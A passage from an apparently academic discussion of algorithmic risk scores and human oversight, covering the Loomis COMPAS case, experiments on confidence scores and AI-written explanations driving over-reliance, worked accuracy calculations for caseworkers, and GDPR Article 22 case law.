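Courts have mostly tried to deal with misleading scores by adding warnings. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts the leading case, which began in February 2013 when someone fired two shots at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Police soon found Eric Loomis's car two miles away. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle.

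Before sentencing Loomis, the court ordered a COMPAS assessment. The program uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten. Loomis and his lawyer saw the scores but could not find out how the program had reached them, because the method was secret. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

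The scores rank a defendant within a comparison group. A ten means that he is in the highest tenth of that group, so an eight does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new crime. A judge who sees a bar near the top of a chart could easily mistake it for a probability.

Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check the accuracy of a secret method, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records used in the assessment, and that the trial judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. A year later, the federal judge in the Houston teachers' case took a stricter view of secrecy and held that people must be able to check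 the result as well as the data.

The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use the scores. Besides holding that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community, it held that judges may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also have to give other reasons that support the sentence. And every report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

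- the company has kept secret how the program weighs the facts and calculates the scores;
- the scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the program classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
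- its designers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate but hard for a judge to use. She learns that the program may be unfair to minorities but not by how much, so she doesn't know whether to ignore the score, lower it by one point or leave it alone. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* made a similar criticism in 2017. The score itself is also unchanged and still comes with no estimate of how likely the defendant is to commit a new crime. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a serious problem in the case.

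In 2021, Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants judged fifty real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had later reoffended. Those who read the warnings changed their estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and they got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the program was often wrong made little difference. Combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers made people follow the program less, but mainly in cases where its advice was closer to the truth.

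The participants were lay people deciding on bail, and a judge who reads the same warnings every week may respond differently. But the experiment gives courts no reason to assume that a warning will correct a misleading display. A general warning can only make a judge trust all the scores less, and to decide better she would have to know which ones to distrust.

### Stated accuracy and confidence scores

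Instead of a warning, the screen could show how often the model is right. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested this in a 2019 experiment in which people used a model's predictions to guess whether speed daters would want to meet again. Buijsman reports that people agreed with the model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time without help should nearly always defer to the first model and rarely to the second, so a six-point gap is very small.

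People responded somewhat more to the accuracy they observed than to the accuracy they were told to expect. Halfway through, they learned how often the model had been right so far. If it had been right every time, they then agreed with it in 85 to 90 percent of cases. If it had been right only 55 percent of the time, they agreed in about 75 percent. Some of this agreement doesn't show reliance on the model, because people would often have given the same answer without it. But it seems that an office can't control how much its staff rely on a model by displaying an accuracy figure.

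Unlike an accuracy figure, which describes the model as a whole, a confidence score describes a single prediction. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90 percent of predictions with a 90 percent score are correct. If the scores are calibrated, a caseworker could follow the predictions with high scores and spend her time on the other files.

In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested the effect of showing people a model's confidence scores. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They followed the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate. This was partly because people and the model tended to do badly on the same cases, so people who rejected an uncertain prediction had no better answer of their own.

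Confidence scores do harm if they are wrong. *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi's 2025 doctoral proposal, describes an experiment in which calibrated scores made people's decisions more accurate, while miscalibrated scores led people to follow bad advice and reject good advice. The experiment was still under review at the time, and the proposal gives no figures. The result is plausible, though, because people who use a score to decide how much to trust a prediction will trust it too much or too little if the score is wrong. An office should therefore check its model's scores against real outcomes before showing them to anyone.

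### Explanations that people can check

Whether an explanation protects users from bad advice seems to depend on how much effort it takes to check. Many people expect explanations to help because a caseworker who can see why the model reached its result should be able to notice when the reasoning is poor.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people to study over-reliance on AI, meaning accepting its suggestions even when they are wrong. A simulated AI system suggested which exit a maze led to, and in some versions it also gave an explanation, such as a highlighted path. The explanation reduced over-reliance for hard mazes, where following a highlighted path is much quicker than solving the maze, but not for easy ones, probably because people could already check the answer with little effort. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also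 relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, so over-reliance isn't simply a fixed weakness of the human mind.

Giving people answers without explanation can make them careless later. In two experiments that Nicolas Spatola published in 2024, a chatbot helped people with reasoning problems by giving them the answer, instructions for finding it, or both. People who got answers relied on the chatbot more than those who got instructions, and did well as long as it was right. When it began to make mistakes, those who had become used to direct answers did markedly worse. Overall, however, any advantage of the instructions did not outweigh the benefit of getting correct answers directly.

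A single explanation can have opposite effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to put items into price classes with the help of an AI system, and showed some of them how each feature had affected its recommendation. The more transparent the system seemed, the less often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But people who found it transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong recommendations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on whether people accepted correct recommendations. The experiment varied only whether people saw the explanations, so it can't prove that these attitudes caused the errors.

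A caseworker in the allowance office can easily check an explanation such as "the file shows no treatment since March" by looking at the file, but to check "length of employment lowered the score by 0.08" she would need to know a great deal about the model. The second explanation might make the model look rigorous without helping her catch any mistakes.

### When a language model argues for the prediction

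The best evidence on how a language model's written explanations affect lay readers comes from medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 lay people twelve photographs each, half of harmless moles and half of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI system's predictions were right for ten of each person's photographs and wrong for two. People judged each photograph with and without the prediction, and each person saw predictions in only one of four forms. One form added a saliency map of the photograph, and another added an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

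The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were these:

| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same with a saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the prediction more often, whether the prediction was right or wrong. In one case, the system had classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Unlike a dermatologist, a lay reader probably doesn't know that some harmless moles look like that.

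On these figures, the written explanation still led to the most correct answers, but the overall differences between the displays were small enough to be due to chance. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation led to 4.8 more correct answers per 100 when the system was right and 6.5 fewer when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, it would increase the number of correct answers for any system that was right more than about 58 percent of the time. This calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless visit to the doctor, so it can't show which display is safer.

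Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The bare prediction raised the share of correct first answers by about 26 points and the written explanation by about 18, though this difference too may be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, but their first answers were right only 11.5 percent of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the physicians' expertise. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students relied on the system more than the physicians did on the same task. One benefit of the written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

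The order of the information also mattered. When physicians saw the prediction and its written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the system was right rose by 19 percentage points. In both experiments, people worked from a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. Xu and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4V may also have made its tone more confident than necessary.

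In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to office work, screening grant proposals. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, and asked 72 experts and 156 volunteers to screen 48 proposals for improving health care. Screeners decided alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when they saw the rationale, and experts were as susceptible as volunteers. This fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes, because a screener can check an objective claim in the proposal but has no quick way to check whether an idea is promising.

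The rationales don't seem to have improved the decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, covers 3,002 screening decisions and finds them no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. In the 2026 version, as *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises it, bare recommendations improved decisions compared with people working alone, but recommendations with rationales did not.

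*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Screeners who read a rationale became especially likely to follow those recommendations, and so turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for decisions that overrule a mistaken recommendation. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, screeners agreed with the model roughly 75 percent of the time both with and without rationales, compared with 54 percent for people who never saw the recommendations. If those figures are right, the rationales may have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many.

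The first version of the study seems to show the opposite for overrides. In that version, screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to reject on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. But Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners may have clicked more because they already had doubts, in which case the rationale didn't produce the scrutiny. The benchmark is also uncertain, because it consists of four experts' opinions, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

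### False precision

The court in the example knows that its figures are exactly right, but real courts don't. A figure of "25 percent" on a screen looks equally authoritative whether it comes from 40 past defendants or 4,000. If 10 of 40 defendants had a new arrest, the standard calculation of sampling error gives a range of about 14 to 40 percent. If 1,000 of 4,000 did, the range is about 24 to 26 percent. Adding a decimal place to the figure based on 40 defendants would make it look more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

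When a risk figure looks more precise than it is, the court can usually correct this by changing the display. It could round the figure, give the range, or write "10 of 40 similar defendants had a new arrest". But suppose local rules recommend jail when the risk of a new arrest is above 20 percent. With only 40 past cases, the court can't tell whether the defendant's group is above or below that line, and changing the display won't fix that. The Houston school district had the same problem with teachers whose scores were just above or below its cutoff of −2.

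A range also covers only the uncertainty from having few cases, not the risk that a model will be inaccurate in another place, which was the Wisconsin court's concern about the national sample. No display can correct for that risk, so a court shouldn't jail people because of a model that nobody has tested locally.

Someone who wants to use the most accurate prediction can object that the judge's own guess is even less certain, and that she doesn't put a range on it. This is a good objection when the court has to choose between two guesses, but it is weaker when the law says what should happen if the evidence is inconclusive. If defendants go free unless the state shows that they are dangerous, neither a prediction too uncertain to show this nor the judge's hunch gives the court grounds to jail anyone. A hospital has no such default, so a doctor who must choose between two treatments today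 may have to rely on the best estimate she has, even if it is shaky.

### Values hidden in a cut-off

The cut-off above which a court calls a risk "high" depends on which errors someone thinks are worse, as the allowance office's cut-off does. For every four people in the top group, jailing them all prevents one arrest and jails three people who would not have been arrested. The court can justify that only if preventing the arrest does at least three times as much good as needlessly jailing one person does harm. Many people would accept this for a violent assault and few would for shoplifting, but a judge can't see this trade-off from the label "high".

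Labels based on rank hide even more. If "high risk" means the top tenth, nobody has compared the harms, and a tenth of people will still have the label however safe the town becomes.

The cut-off doesn't affect the prediction, so the remedy is usually to change the display. The screen could show the probability, state which outcome it refers to, and put any recommendation in a separate place with the name of the body that wrote it. Defenders of labels can reply that each judge would then apply their own cut-off, and similar defendants would be treated differently depending on who heard their case. This is a real problem, and it is a reason for a public body to set the cut-off openly and explain it, so that judges apply the same standard and everyone can see what it is.

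The hidden cut-off becomes a reason to reject the prediction if the court can't separate the prediction from it. If a vendor supplies only a label or a rank and refuses to disclose the probability behind it, the court has to accept the vendor's view of how many harmless people it is worth jailing to prevent one arrest. A private company has no authority to decide that, even if the court is warned that the company's method is secret.

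### Persuasion that bypasses judgement

Influence is not wrong in itself. When a colleague changes a caseworker's mind by pointing out a report she overlooked, the caseworker has new information to judge. A fluent paragraph can change her mind without giving her anything new to judge. Fregosi describes a clinician who accepts a diagnosis after reading a persuasive explanation, and asks whether the explanation reinforced her reasoning or bypassed it.

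Comparing how people respond to right and wrong predictions can show whether a display informs or pressures them. If it gives them something to judge by, they should follow more of the right predictions without following more of the wrong ones. In the skin study, the written explanation made lay people follow more of both, so it seems to have pressured them rather than informed them. A court can test for framing more simply by showing a judge the other true description after she has decided. If she would have released the defendant on reading "75 in 100", her decision to jail him depended on the wording.

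If a model is right 950 times in 1,000, persuasive text that makes caseworkers follow it will usually improve their decisions. But the same text would be just as persuasive if the model were bad, and caseworkers would be less likely to notice if a good model deteriorated. Using such text to make staff follow the model every time is also somewhat dishonest, because applicants will think that a caseworker has considered their files. An office that wants that result can automate the decision openly and take responsibility for it.

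The office can try other displays first. For early screening, *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests withholding rationales, or having the model make the best case for a proposal before anyone scores it, to balance people's tendency to dwell on risks. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a more general approach called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possibility but makes no recommendation. Fregosi proposes a "judicial" display, which presents arguments for two diagnoses and leaves the clinician to choose.

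Two-sided displays can also mislead. If one diagnosis has a probability of 95 percent and the other 5 percent, two equally eloquent paragraphs make them look equally likely. Showing the probabilities next to the evidence would remove some of this false balance. Fregosi's arguments are also meant to persuade and need not be factual. She herself expected clinicians to be more accurate with a single recommendation, though perhaps less confident in their decision.

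If the office has tried several displays and its caseworkers still follow wrong predictions as readily as right ones, it shouldn't show them the prediction in cases where their own judgement is supposed to count. The reason is clearest when the decision involves more than a forecast. A caseworker deciding whether fear excuses a late application doesn't need to know how long the applicant will be ill, and seeing a low score beside the applicant's name could make the caseworker less generous for no good reason.

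### What to tell the person concerned

The applicant, defendant or patient also receives the result in some form, usually with less help in interpreting it than an official gets. Suppose the allowance office refuses the applicant who has a 40 percent chance of a long illness, because its cut-off is 50 percent. If its letter tells her that a long illness is "unlikely", she might well conclude that a doctor has looked at her case and that arguing is pointless.

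The office could instead write to the applicant: "Of every 100 applicants with records like yours, about 40 were ill for more than a year. We pay when that number is 50 or more." She would then know that the office predicted her illness from other people's records and that she came fairly close to the limit. She could send in a new medical report, or complain that an office which refuses people with a 40 percent chance cares too much about saving money. The letter should also state who set the limit, which records the office used and how uncertain the figure is. If the office doesn't know these things, it has a reason not to refuse her based on the prediction.

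Applicants are in much the same position as the lay people in the skin study. They can't easily tell a good paragraph about their case from a bad one, and the office sending the letter saves money if they don't appeal. A letter written by a language model could therefore discourage people from appeals they would have won. The office could test its letters by sending different versions at random and having someone review a sample of the refusals that weren't appealed. If the fluent version reduces justified appeals as much as hopeless ones, the office should stop using it.

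Patients often make the decision themselves, so the framing of a prediction can change which treatment they get. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Fewer chose surgery when they read how many people died than when they read how many survived, although the numbers were equivalent. A doctor who passes on an algorithm's estimate should probably give both figures, because a patient who hears only one may choose based on the wording.

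Hearing a prediction can affect whether it comes true. Bradley Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested people's genes and then told them at random that they had either a gene that made exercise harder or one that protected them. People told they had the unfavourable gene did worse on a treadmill, whichever one they had. The experiment measured only short-term effects, but it suggests that telling an applicant she will probably be ill for years could slow her recovery. If the office pays her the allowance, she doesn't need the forecast to contest a refusal, so the office could let her choose whether to see it.

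## Whether human oversight keeps the decision human and improves it

Many offices respond to worries about a model by having a caseworker read its prediction and make the decision. They expect this human oversight to keep the decision in human hands and to catch the model's mistakes. Whether it does either depends on what the caseworker does when her own judgment differs from the prediction.

### The accuracy of a caseworker with a model

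Suppose each caseworker in the allowance office makes up her own mind about whether an illness will last more than a year, then sees the first model's answer and may change hers. In 550 of the 1,000 applications they are both right. In 250 only the model is right, so she gets the case right if she switches to its answer. In 120 only she is right, so she gets it right if she doesn't switch. In the other 80 they give the same wrong answer, and nothing prompts her to reconsider. Her final accuracy is therefore

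b + m × s₁ + c × (1 − s₂),

where b is the share of cases that both get right, m the share that only the model gets right, and c the share that only the caseworker gets right. She switches at the rate s₁ when only the model is right and at the rate s₂ when only she is.

| Switches when only the model is right | Switches when only she is right | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 670 |
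| 28 percent | 28 percent | 706 |
| Always | Always | 800 |
| 90 percent | 50 percent | 835 |
| Always | Never | 920 |

If she switches to the model's answer equally often when she is right and when the model is right, the office makes 670 right decisions plus 130 times her switching rate. So a caseworker who can't tell good advice from bad does better with the model than alone, because the model is more accurate on average, but she never does better than the model. To beat it, she has to keep her own answer more than about twice as often when she is right as when the model is, because keeping it is a mistake in 250 cases and helps in only 120.

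In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out the equivalent for people who see the advice from the start. A person's final accuracy is the share of cases in which they follow right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. A reviewer therefore improves on the model only if she overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones, which gets harder as models improve. With the better model, which is right in 950 cases, a caseworker who overrides one right recommendation in twenty turns about 48 correct decisions into wrong ones. She would have to override nearly all of the model's 50 errors to make up for that.

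### How well people tell good advice from bad

The switching rate of 28 percent is close to the rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, and after each answer they saw the model's and could change their own. People who saw only the model's answer switched 29.6 percent of the time when only the model was right and 28.1 percent of the time when only they were right. Their accuracy was 55.5 percent before they saw the advice and 53.9 percent afterwards.

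The model in this experiment was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Always following it would have scored 50 percent, so people lost nothing on average by mostly ignoring it. This undercuts Buijsman's use of the experiment as evidence that people waste a model much more accurate than they are, though the experiment does show that they could hardly tell when to follow it.

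Other participants also saw which words had most influenced the model. They switched in 38.9 percent of the cases where only the model was right and in 30.6 percent of the cases where only they were right. At these rates the allowance office would get about 731 decisions right, which is more than 706 but fewer than the 800 it could get right by letting the model decide. Real caseworkers would probably switch more often once they learned that the model was usually right.

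*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures how often people follow advice separately from how well they judge when to follow it. It reanalyses an earlier experiment with hotel reviews, in which some people saw a heatmap of influential words and others learned how accurate the model was. Those who knew its accuracy were better at recognising when it would outperform them.

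In most newer experiments, explanations change how much advice people follow, but there is little sign that they help people judge it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

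A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, presumably because this gave them something to check. The review also covers a test of three measures against over-reliance. All three reduced it in some conditions, but people generally became no better at telling when to follow the advice, and some became more confident after relying on it badly.

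*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation, reports experiments in which misjudging a system's competence could lead people to over-rely on it, while misjudging their own could lead them to under-rely on it. Explanations sometimes made this worse, because people came away thinking they understood the system better than they did.

A more accurate model can also make its reviewer less careful. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. According to Buijsman, recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate system. They also spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system and worse with the more accurate one, and in general they were more inclined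 to think for themselves. An office that improves its model may therefore get less attentive reviewers just as errors become rarer and harder to find.

### Judges with risk scores

Most of these experiments used volunteers with little at stake. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment on real defendants. A judge decided whether to demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the tool's scores and a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

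In such a trial, nobody knows how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment still makes a comparison possible. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 defendants each include the same unknown number, N, who would behave well on a signature bond. In the first group, a judge without advice releases 750 people on a bond, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. In the second, a judge with advice releases 740, of whom 610 behave well and 130 don't. The judge therefore demands bail needlessly from N − 600 people in the first group and N − 610 in the second. Adding the mistaken releases gives N − 450 errors without advice and N − 480 with it, so the advice prevents 30 errors whatever N is.

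In the real trial, the advice did not significantly change the judge's errors about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75 percent when the judge had. The tool recommended cash bail in roughly 36 percent of cases, but the judge required it in about 25 percent, with or without the advice.

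Following the tool every time would have led to more needless demands for bail. Whether that makes the tool worse than the judge depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the unaided judge did better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. The judge also did better if a new violent offence is less than about three times as bad as needless bail. Many people would consider a violent offence much worse than that, and the data don't show whether the tool or the judge does better in that case. These are interim results from one county, which the researchers present as an illustration of their method.

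This result need not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that an algorithm could greatly improve on New York's judges, because the Public Safety Assessment is a short list of points and local officials decide how its scores lead to a recommendation. If a tool's advice is no better than the judge's own decisions, the judge can gain from it only by recognising when it is right.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. This was partly because young defendants tend to have high scores, while judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency. Under the formula, such leniency would count as under-reliance whenever the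 defendant reoffended, even if the judge fully agreed with the prediction but thought that a 19-year-old deserved a shorter sentence.

In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, judges have largely kept these decisions human, but the public has gained little of the accuracy the tools were supposed to bring.

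### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as noticing an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases, and that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

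In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use in sentencing, partly because judges could disagree with the scores. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and governments, criticises this reasoning. It argues that human supervision can help make sure a tool is fit for its purpose, but can't make up for using one that isn't. It also agrees with Strandburg that a judge can't weigh a score properly without knowing the reasons for it.

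The chapter's example from medicine is the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire for estimating whether a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. Its author intended it to help doctors identify patients who needed closer observation, not to justify denying anyone the drugs. But doctors who were free to disregard high scores have refused or withdrawn treatment because of them. This has particularly affected women in severe pain, since a history of childhood sexual abuse adds to the score only for female patients.

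Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence for the kind of oversight it plans. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

The trial in Dane County gives Green's critics some support. If the recommendations had been binding, over a third of defendants would have faced cash bail instead of a quarter, so the judge's freedom to disagree protected people from harsh recommendations. Green could reply that the county would have protected them just as well by not using the tool. His argument is strongest against tools that nobody has shown to be accurate. At the allowance office, by contrast, caseworkers' oversight might reduce the number of correct decisions from the model's 800 to 706.

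### Do outcomes favour explanations?

Buijsman applies this second problem to the debate over opaque models. Defenders of these models care about outcomes, so he argues that they should judge the whole arrangement by its outcomes, including what people do with the model's answers. He gives two reasons why explanations would improve those outcomes. A caseworker who understood why the model gave an answer could tell more easily when to follow it, and mistakes would be easier to correct, both on appeal and in the model itself. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but the causes of most errors are less obvious.

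Experiments on reliance have so far given little support to the first reason. Buijsman acknowledges this, but points out that people who saw the usual explanations were also no better at predicting what a model would do. He infers that the explanations had not led them to understand the model, so these experiments can't show what real understanding would achieve. People did better with explanations that were easy to check, such as the highlighted paths in the maze experiments. His reading is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast about explanations that nobody can yet give for most opaque models.

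If caseworkers reduce the number of right decisions from 800 to 706, and only accuracy matters, a simpler remedy is to take them out of the decision, which would recover all 94. Highlighting the influential words would recover only about 25, at the rates that Schemmer and colleagues found. So the argument from reliance works only if a person has to stay in the decision for another reason, such as a legal duty or the need for someone to answer for the result. Buijsman himself accepts that if an opaque model leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

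The argument that explanations help correct mistakes is stronger. Refused applicants can appeal even when no caseworker took part in the decision, and an explanation may help them win.

### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman would reserve opaque models for tasks where a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the model. One of his examples is a system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, but does not determine whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides that from the test results, which she understands and can explain to the patient or a colleague.

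This works well for the tests that the doctor orders. But if the system never suggests the test that would have revealed a different disease, she can sincerely give a clear explanation that is wrong, and the test results won't reveal the omission. The allowance office would run the same risk if a model chose which medical reports to request. The office could guard against this by requesting every relevant report for a random sample of applicants and checking whether the extra ones would have changed the decision.

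In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists usually read each image. In a study of about 55,600 women, Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared this with one radiologist and an AI system reading independently. The radiologist and the system found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Having two readers helps because either can flag an image. If each misses 20 percent of cancers and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 4 percent. But if each also wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy women, together they will wrongly flag nearly 10 percent.

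A radiologist can explain the eventual diagnosis without mentioning the AI system. But if only the system flagged a woman's image, perhaps nobody can tell her what looked suspicious. Buijsman accepts that flagging someone is a high-stakes decision. Flagging still seems a fair use of an opaque model, because further tests soon give her a result that a doctor can explain.

The insurance company in his third example automatically pays claims that a model scores highly. An employee decides the rest without the model, and the company tells her these are complicated cases that need human attention. This is the arrangement suggested earlier for the allowance office, where the model's 600 grants stand, including 50 wrong ones, and caseworkers decide the other 400 files without the scores.

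Over all 1,000 applications, the caseworkers are right in about 69 percent of the cases that the model gets right and 60 percent of those it gets wrong. If these rates also hold for the 400 files, the caseworkers will decide about 262 correctly (172 + 90). With the 550 correct grants, that makes 812 right decisions, 12 more than the model alone and 106 more than caseworkers get right when they see every score and switch 28 percent of the time. The arrangement does well because most of the model's errors are refusals. If the 400 files are unusually hard and the caseworkers get only 220 right, the total falls to 770.

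Even if the scores are hidden, caseworkers will soon realise that they receive only applications that the model declined to grant. They may then lean towards refusing, which is probably why the company describes the cases as complicated. A refused applicant may also ask why the office paid someone with the same illness. If the model granted that application, no caseworker can explain why she was treated differently, even if the office can fully explain her refusal. The office could reduce this problem by having caseworkers also decide a sample of the automatic grants, and by giving refused applicants the results for cases like theirs.

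An office can also change the kind of output the model gives the person. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI system that made recommendations with one that only offered analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, while recommendations did the reverse. Analysis alone reduced both when the system performed poorly. An office would therefore need to know how well its model performs before choosing a role for it.

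Another possibility is to give people the cases in which the model is least certain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when the predicted probability p is 0 or 1, and it is 1 when p is one half. If the office set the limit at 0.9, caseworkers would get every applicant with a score between about 32 and 68 percent, including the one with a 40 percent chance of a long illness.

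The office could withhold these uncertain predictions from the caseworker or show them with a warning flag. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding them carries a greater risk of unlawful discrimination in Britain. Predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare in the model's data, so withholding the uncertain ones would mean that members of those groups more often face slower and less consistent decisions. A flag leaves the caseworker with the prediction, though it isn't clear that her decisions would improve. It is also unclear why she would do better alone in these cases, since they may be hard for her too.

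### When the law treats a decision as automated

The European right that Huq criticises comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect people in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, so the allowance office would generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 also makes no exception for favourable decisions, so the office would need a legal basis even for automatic grants.

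Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities have long held that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review must be more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

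In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA refused to tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the referring German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted, the woman would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation and the bank could not have given one. The court left it to the German court to decide whether German law permitted the scoring.

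The ruling makes a reviewer's actual behaviour legally important. If the allowance office buys its scores from a vendor and caseworkers follow nearly all of them, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signs every letter. This is much less likely if caseworkers change their decision to match the score in only 28 percent of disagreements. The law therefore treats the decision as more human when caseworkers ignore more of the scores, even if those scores are correct, and a court does not have to assess whether a decision was good to find that a person made it.

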